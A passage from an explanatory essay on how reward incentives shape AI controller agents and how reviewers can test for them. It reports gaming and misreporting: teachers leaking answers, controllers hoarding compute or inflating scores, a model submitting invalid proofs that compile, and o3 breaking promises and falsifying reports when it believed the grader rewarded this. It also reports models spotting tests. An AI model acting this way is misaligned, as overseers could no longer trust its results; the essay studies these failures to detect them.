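which means b must be at least 1. By paying 1, the principal raises its expected profit to 0.9 × (1.56 − 1), or 0.5.

When a task has many steps, the agent's current action also affects which contracts it will see later. To handle this, Ivanov and colleagues start with any set of contracts, such as ones that pay nothing, and find the agent's best response. Then they hold the agent's behavior fixed, find the principal's best contracts against it, and repeat.

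If the interaction lasts T steps, this procedure provably reaches an equilibrium in at most T + 1 rounds. Both sides settle on their choices for the last step first, because there is no future to consider there, then for the step before it, and so on back to the start. In the resulting equilibrium, the principal's contract is its best choice in every situation that could arise, including those that never do. The principal therefore cannot rely on threats it would not want to carry out, so it may get less than it could by committing to a plan in advance.

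The proof assumes that each side finds its exact best response. When the responses are learned approximations, a payment that is slightly too low can change the agent's choice. Ivanov and colleagues show that small extra payments can limit the resulting loss. In randomly generated games, the principal came within 1–2% of the best possible result even without these extra payments.

They also tried the method on the Coin Game, in which two agents collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent earns 1 for a coin of its own color and 0.2 for one of the other color. Selfish agents take each other's coins, although both would do better if they didn't. The principal aimed first to maximize the agents' total earnings and second to keep its payments low. It recommended actions and set payments so that following its advice would be best for each agent whatever the other did.

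During training, the agents earned as much as fully cooperative ones, and the payments came to just over 30% of their total earnings. Ivanov and colleagues then trained new agents from scratch under the learned contracts. The new agents did almost as well and followed the advice in 80–90% of situations. Paying the same budget as a fixed share of earnings worked much worse, because it overpaid in some situations and underpaid in others.

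Holding the agent fixed while the principal learns also limits what the principal can gain by changing the agent. In the theoretical version of the method, the principal can influence the agent only through the contracts it offers. It can't gain from leaving the agent with bad habits, because the agent finds a new best response each round. But a principal rewarded for passed tests will still learn which contracts get tests passed for the least reward to the agent.

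### Changing the learners to make later scores easier

If changing the subordinates raises scores only later, a designer might try to remove the incentive to change them by training the controller on today's scores alone. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) found that this can fail. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a system causes in the distribution of its own inputs. A news recommender causes it by driving away readers whose clicks are hard to predict, and a controller causes it by changing the agents whose work it receives.

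One of their tests is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a learner plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next round's reward by 1. A learner trained only on its current reward should therefore always defect. A learner that cooperates fails the test, because it is improving its future situation when it should have no reason to.

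With a basic learning algorithm, the learners passed. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many learners then failed by cooperating, although each still learned only from its current reward. A learner that happened to cooperate put itself in better situations over time, so it scored higher when the outer loop compared the learners, and it was copied. Failures were more common with large populations and short intervals.

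This happened even when the outer loop compared learners after every round. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last round too, so it tends to be in a good situation when the learners are compared. The same correlation can mislead an algorithm with no outer loop. Q-learning, for example, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

A designer can create an outer loop without meaning to. Suppose a company trains twenty controllers on each day's scores and, once a month, replaces the worst with copies of the best. One controller happens to spend some time getting its agents to learn fake fixes. This lowers its score slightly that day but raises its scores for the rest of the month, so the company copies it. Choosing training settings by their long-term results can have the same effect.

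Krueger and colleagues propose "context swapping", which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. Then a learner that cooperates improves the next learner's situation instead of its own, so it loses its advantage when the outer loop compares the learners. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level without an outer loop, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and a comparison after every round.

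In a more complicated simulation of news recommendation, the outer loop made the recommenders more accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further, and swapping didn't solve this. Recommendations changed the readers in this simulation whatever the algorithm did, so algorithms could differ only in how much they changed them.

For controllers, swapping would mean rotating them among teams of learning agents. This would discourage a controller from teaching its agents to cheat, because the lessons would mostly help its rivals. But it would discourage teaching them to write better code for the same reason, and frequent moves would waste what each controller had learned about a project. Rotation probably makes the most sense when a designer doesn't rely on controllers to train their agents.

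### Teachers that give away the answer

The simplest way for a controller that mainly teaches to inflate its subordinates' results is to tell them the answers. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) faced this problem at Sakana AI in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*. Their teacher is a language model that receives a problem with its solution and writes an explanation. A frozen student model reads the explanation, and the teacher gets a higher reward if the student then assigns the solution a higher probability. Other student models later learn from the explanations and try new problems on their own.

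The easiest way to make a solution probable is to repeat it in the explanation, which teaches the student nothing about solving the next problem. Cetin and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty:

r = r_SS − λ · r_KL

The term r_SS measures the probability the student assigns to the solution after reading the explanation. The term r_KL compares the teacher's predictions for each word of the explanation with the student's predictions when the student has seen only the problem and the explanation so far. This second term is large when the explanation makes leaps the student could not have followed.

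Suppose a good explanation has an r_SS of −0.3 and an r_KL of 0.2, while one that gives the answer away has an r_SS of −0.05 and an r_KL of 0.6. Without the r_KL penalty, the explanation that gives the answer away gets a higher reward. With the penalty weighted by λ = 3, the value Cetin and colleagues used, the good explanation gets −0.9 and the other gets −1.85.

Without the penalty, the teacher did learn to repeat the solutions. Students trained on its explanations averaged 34.1 on three tests of mathematics and science, below the 39.2 they scored before any teaching. Students of a teacher trained with the full reward averaged 49.5. This shows that a system rewarded for another system's measured results can raise those results while leaving the other system worse off.

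The teacher also exploited a reward that used only averages over words, by padding its explanations with easy steps so that the hard ones counted for less. Adding a small term for the worst word to each part of the reward fixed this and raised the students' average score from 47.4 to 49.5.

The penalty works against the teacher giving away answers because Cetin and colleagues anticipated that trick. Rewarding the teacher for how well students do on new problems without its help would be a more general defense, but it would require training a student each time the teacher was scored.

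Cetin and colleagues left open what would happen if the teacher and the student learned together. The teacher could adapt to what the student finds difficult. But training the student on the teacher's explanations would also make them less surprising to it, so the penalty would shrink even if the student learned nothing useful. Measuring the penalty with a separate, frozen student would prevent that.

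## Testing a controller for these incentives

Finding out what a controller learned from its reward requires testing the trained controller, because a list of its moves and the reward for each shows only what it could have learned. A reviewer can start with tests that need only the controller's logs and leave the most resource-intensive test, which requires retraining copies of the controller, until last.

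### Comparing scores with a held-out outcome

The designer saves a copy of the controller at regular intervals during training, and the reviewer runs every copy on the same tickets. For each copy, the reviewer records the subordinates' pass rate on the visible tests and a held-out outcome (a measure that never affects the reward, such as users' judgment of the repaired program). The figures in this table are invented.

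| Training steps | Pass rate on visible tests | Held-out outcome | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| 100 | 70% | 64% | 6 points |
| 200 | 80% | 66% | 14 points |
| 300 | 90% | 58% | 32 points |

For the first 100 steps, the controller gets better work out of its team. Over the next 100, most of the improvement is in the scores alone, and after that, further training makes the work worse. A constant gap between the scores and the held-out measure is less worrying, because the held-out measure may be stricter.

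The held-out outcome has to cover every ticket that arrived, weighted by its worth, so that declining hard tickets counts against the controller.

The reviewer also needs the figures for step 0, since a gap can exist before training starts. *Putnam 2025 Problems in Rocq using Opus 4.6 and Rocq-MCP* (Baudart, Lelarge and colleagues, 2026) describes an early trial in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to prove 244 theorems in Rocq, a program that checks proofs. It proved 198 of them. In another 20 cases, it wrote files that compiled without errors but were invalid because they either used a command that skips the proof or redefined terms in the theorem. A reward for compiling would have credited the model with at least 89% of the theorems, although it had proved 81%.

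This test can miss hoarding entirely, because a controller that takes another team's computing power may produce perfectly good work.

### Changing the price of resources

The reviewer tests for hoarding by varying the price of computing power and the team's need for it separately. Team A in the earlier example gains 5, 3, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.2 from successive units, so its controller should take four at a price of 0.75, three at 1.5, two at 2.5 and one at 4. If it takes six at every price, it is ignoring the price. If it also takes six when the queue is nearly empty, it isn't responding to need either, and hoarding becomes a plausible explanation.

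Another explanation is that the controller can't apply what it knows about prices while it is busy with the work. *AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) reports a similar problem in single agents. In its game, 60 items of eight types arrive one at a time. An agent can claim a few types, and each claim earns a point for that item and every later item of the same type. An agent does better if it waits to see which types keep coming up. The items are colored balls in one version and mathematical problems in another, where the agent has to write a program that solves a type of problem to claim it.

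Wang and Xu then deducted points for each claim. In the ball game, Claude Haiku 4.5 claimed between 14% and 35% of types on first sight when there was no deduction, depending on how many claims it could make. It claimed between 1% and 6% when the deduction was 24 points, at which almost no type is worth claiming. When it had to write code, it claimed at least 85% on first sight whatever the deduction. Nobody had rewarded it for wasting claims, and the ball game shows that it could respond to a deduction. A reviewer who sees a controller ignore deductions should therefore give it the same choice in a simpler form before concluding anything about its reward.

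Training on varied prices may help. Su, Diao and colleagues (*ToolOrchestra*, 2025) trained a small controller, Orchestrator-8B, on many price lists and then tested it on a new one. Its average cost per task fell from 9.2 to 7.5 cents with almost no change in accuracy, while the costs of six untrained controllers fell by at most 9%. Orchestrator-8B may have shifted work toward whatever had become cheaper, or it may already have been using the models whose prices fell. A reviewer would need to see the controller's choices, but Su and colleagues don't report how they changed.

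### Swapping the subordinates

Next, the reviewer swaps the names of two coding agents. A controller that keeps sending hard tickets to the same name is following a habit, while one that soon moves them to the better agent is tracking performance. The reviewer can check which kind of performance it tracks by adding an agent that passes more visible tests but does worse on the held-out outcome. A controller that can't see the difference will prefer this agent. It is more worrying if the controller still prefers the agent after reading users' complaints that its fixes don't work.

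Some of a controller's preferences come from its underlying model. Su and colleagues had GPT-5, with no training as a controller, direct four models, two of them from OpenAI, with instructions to get the best results at the lowest cost. In 98% of cases it called itself or GPT-5-mini. The reviewer should therefore also run the swap on the controller before it is trained, and attribute only the differences after training to the reward.

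*DecisionBench* (2026) offers two useful measures for this. One compares how often a controller picks models from its own vendor with the share expected by chance,

(k − 1) / (N − 1)

where the pool has N models and k of them, including the controller, come from that vendor. With three out of eleven, chance gives 20%. The other measure is how often the controller picks the model with the best record on the skill the task needs. A controller that often picks its own vendor's models may simply be right about them, but not if it also scores badly on the second measure.

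Replacing the subordinate models also shows how much of a good result is due to them. When Su and colleagues replaced the models Orchestrator-8B had trained with, its score on a set of very hard exam questions fell from 37.1% to 22.0%. The best untrained controller's score fell from 34.6% to 17.8%, so most of the drop probably came from the weaker models, and Orchestrator-8B kept its lead. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2026) likewise report in *Uno-Orchestra* that their controller stayed ahead of its rivals when it had weaker workers. These results are evidence of skill at directing other models, but they can't rule out that a controller would also exploit a faulty score.

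### Announcing that the reward will end

Haegele detected talent hoarding by studying 1,359 cases in which a manager changed jobs. A reviewer can adapt this method by telling the controller that, from tomorrow, its reward will depend on a different team's scores.

The message should add that the current team's work will continue and matters as much as before. Otherwise even an honest controller would give up its agents, because they would have no work left. Some episodes should instead include a message of similar length about something irrelevant, such as a change of server, to test whether any announcement affects the controller's behavior.

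Suppose the controller refuses to lend its best agent in 60% of episodes with the irrelevant message and 20% with the real one. The reward for this team then probably explains most of the refusals. If the controller refuses in 60% of episodes with either message, it may have a habit of refusing, have good reasons to keep the agent, or not believe the message. The reviewer should also watch the quality of the work. If the controller stops checking its agents' code once their scores no longer count, it was checking for the sake of the scores.

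Moving a human manager to a new post changes much more than pay, including which colleagues the manager sees. With an AI controller, a reviewer can change the reward and keep everything else the same. But the controller may recognize a message announcing the change as a test, which is a good reason to change its beliefs about the reward in some other way.

### Instilling conflicting beliefs

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) examines whether reinforcement learning makes a model more inclined to do what it thinks its grader rewards when users or developers want something else. Normally, a model that follows its grader can't be told apart from one that follows its developers, because the grader rewards what the developers want. To separate the two, the researchers changed models' beliefs by training them on invented documents.

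The experiment used four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved from early to late in a single training run for capabilities, with no safety training. For each belief, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers, that treated the belief as true. The documents described what each party wanted but never how an AI system behaved, so o3 had no behavior to copy from them.

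In early trials with one belief at a time, a model that learned what one party wanted often assumed that the others wanted it too. Højmark and colleagues therefore always instilled two opposed beliefs. One copy of the model learned that the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. A second copy learned the reverse. If R is how often a copy uses the first style, the effect of the grader is

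R(grader wants it, users don't) − R(users want it, grader doesn't)

The result is positive for a model that follows the grader, negative for one that follows users, and about zero for one that ignores both. Højmark and colleagues converted each rate R to log-odds, log(R/(1 − R)), before subtracting so that they could compare common and rare styles.

The experiment used three style choices with no right answer, such as single or double quotation marks. It set the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and (as a control) EU law against one another in pairs. Testing six pairs, three styles and two directions took 36 trained copies of each version of o3, which were run on 14 sets of coding tasks.

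Later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other three parties. Results changed comparatively little when the grader wasn't involved, so the later versions hadn't just become more responsive to documents in general. The shift toward the grader was clear on short programming tasks but mixed on some others, including the longer exercises closest to real work.

They then tested a more consequential choice. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain file-editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise, in about 300 episodes per condition.

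| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing and leadership wants honesty | Believes the grader rewards honesty and leadership wants the task finished | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference grew from about 0.75 to 4.2 in log-odds. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern.

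There is some evidence that the method measures what it should. Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, one to please users and one to please leadership. The method mostly identified which was which, though the copy trained to please users still leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also tested a version of the model that had learned to cheat on coding tests after training by Redwood Research, an AI safety group. On one style, the average effect of the grader was 86 percentage points for this version and 33 for the original.

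These models did their own coding and did not direct other systems. To test a controller, a reviewer could teach one copy that the grader counts passed tickets while users want hard tickets attempted, teach another copy the reverse, and compare how many hard tickets each copy declines. A large difference would mean that how the controller allocates work depends on what it thinks earns reward.

A small difference would be weaker evidence. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model could just mean that the model didn't adopt the beliefs. The rise across versions was also observed in only one training run of one model.

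### How many episodes a test needs

Suppose a controller over-claims, meaning that it asks for more computing power than its tickets can use, in 40% of episodes under one condition. The reviewer wants to be able to detect a rise to 60% under another. The usual formula for the number of episodes in each condition is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The result is 7.85 × 0.48 / 0.04, or about 95 episodes per condition. Smaller effects need far more. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% takes about 385.

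A reviewer who runs five independent tests at the 5% level has a 23% chance of at least one false alarm if nothing is wrong. Using a 1% level for each test lowers this chance to about 5% but raises the number of episodes required from 95 to 141.

The formula also assumes independent episodes, but 95 runs of the same ticket are not independent. Wang and Xu dealt with this by using the same 24 sequences of items in every condition and treating each sequence as one observation. To test whether one reward causes more over-claiming than another, the reviewer has to compare several training runs under each reward, because even many episodes from one trained controller measure only that controller.

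### Telling a bad incentive from poor skill

A controller can waste resources because its reward favors waste or because it plans badly. Two experiments from 2026 show how similar the two cases can look.

*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding products on 354 tasks, with and without permission to create subordinates. In one run, the controller in Kimi Code had to rebuild a program that highlights log files. It assigned 17 subordinates to investigate how the original behaved and none to write code. It waited for all their reports, ran out of time while planning the program, and passed 0 of 785 tests.

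Baudart and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, to prove in Rocq. It created 141 subordinates and solved ten of the problems. It sent at least 82 subordinates to one hard problem, which it solved after 46 hours, and 91 to another, which it never solved, so some must have worked on both. Many worked on the same obstacle without a new approach. The two unsolved problems took roughly 800 million of the 1.9 billion tokens used.

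The first case looks like the fake parallelism that a controller can learn when it is rewarded for launching subordinates, and the second looks like hoarding. Neither case alone shows that an incentive caused the behavior, because neither research team varied a reward or a price. Li and colleagues found many failures that look more like bad planning. In one, the controller assumed that its subordinates had two hours when the whole task was limited to 40 minutes. In the Putnam experiment, no other team was waiting for the computing power, and persistence eventually solved one of the two problems. Zhang found no published method for training a controller to decide when to stop, so the controller may never have learned to.

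The legal scholar Kolt (2025) argues in *Governing AI Agents* that this is the usual situation. Kolt points out that pay and penalties work on people through self-interest, which AI agents don't have by default. Giving them self-interest would create the conflicts of interest that the law of agency tries to prevent. A chief executive who harms shareholders may be disloyal, but an AI customer-service agent that misstates a company's policy probably lacks the competence to handle an unfamiliar case.

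This is a good warning against seeing a motive in every failure, but an incentive in the sense used here needs no motive, and training can reward either kind of failure. Suppose every attempt to rebuild the log program fails, and the controller earns a small auxiliary reward for each subordinate it launches. The plan with 17 investigators then earns the most, so training strengthens it, although it began as a planning mistake. Training may also leave a skill undeveloped. Wang and Xu suggest that models buy too early when they write code because developers train them on unrelated problems with separate rewards, where saving for later has no benefit. The late version of o3, however, was able to keep its promise. Whether it did depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, which is hard to describe as a lack of skill.

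The direction of a controller's errors can help show whether they come from the reward or from poor estimation. A controller that estimates needs poorly should ask for too little about as often as too much. If it asks for too much in 55 episodes out of 100 and too little in 3, and extra units carry no penalty, the reward is a plausible cause. However, an estimator biased upward would produce the same pattern, so the reviewer should add a substantial penalty for extra units during further training and check whether the errors shrink or reverse.

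Information and practice reduce mistakes caused by poor skill. If a controller stops waiting for late subordinates once it knows the deadline, or stops sending investigators after seeing a few good plans, it lacked that information or those examples. More training on the same reward should also reduce mistakes that lower the reward, while mistakes that raise it will become more common. The reviewer can check this with the saved copies from the first test.

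The most direct evidence comes from training two sets of controllers from the same starting point on the same tasks, with only the reward different. If the controllers rewarded for launching subordinates launch many investigators and the others don't, the reward caused the difference. This test takes more resources than the others, so it makes sense to save it for a failure they couldn't explain.

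### When the controller recognizes the test

A controller that wants a good grade will behave well if it realizes that someone is testing it for that motive. Højmark and colleagues give examples from trials in which the prompt stated the grader's preference. Two models would have passed, one after reasoning that it should side with users because graders would reward that, and the other after deciding that the stated preference was a trap.

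A pass is the expected result both for a well-behaved controller and for a reward-seeking one that recognized the test. A failure is more informative, because a controller has little reason to fake one. Instilling beliefs through documents makes the test harder to recognize, but Højmark and colleagues expect that more capable models may notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

Searching the controller's reasoning for mentions of a test helps only partly. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8 contained internal signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never put the thought into words. A safer approach is to make the test resemble ordinary work, for example by changing a real price on a real queue without announcing the experiment, and to compare the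 results with the controller's everyday logs.

Even a test that the controller doesn't recognize can miss rare behavior. If a controller never over-claims in 95 episodes, its true rate of over-claiming could still be about 3%, or 30 cases a day at 1,000 jobs a day.
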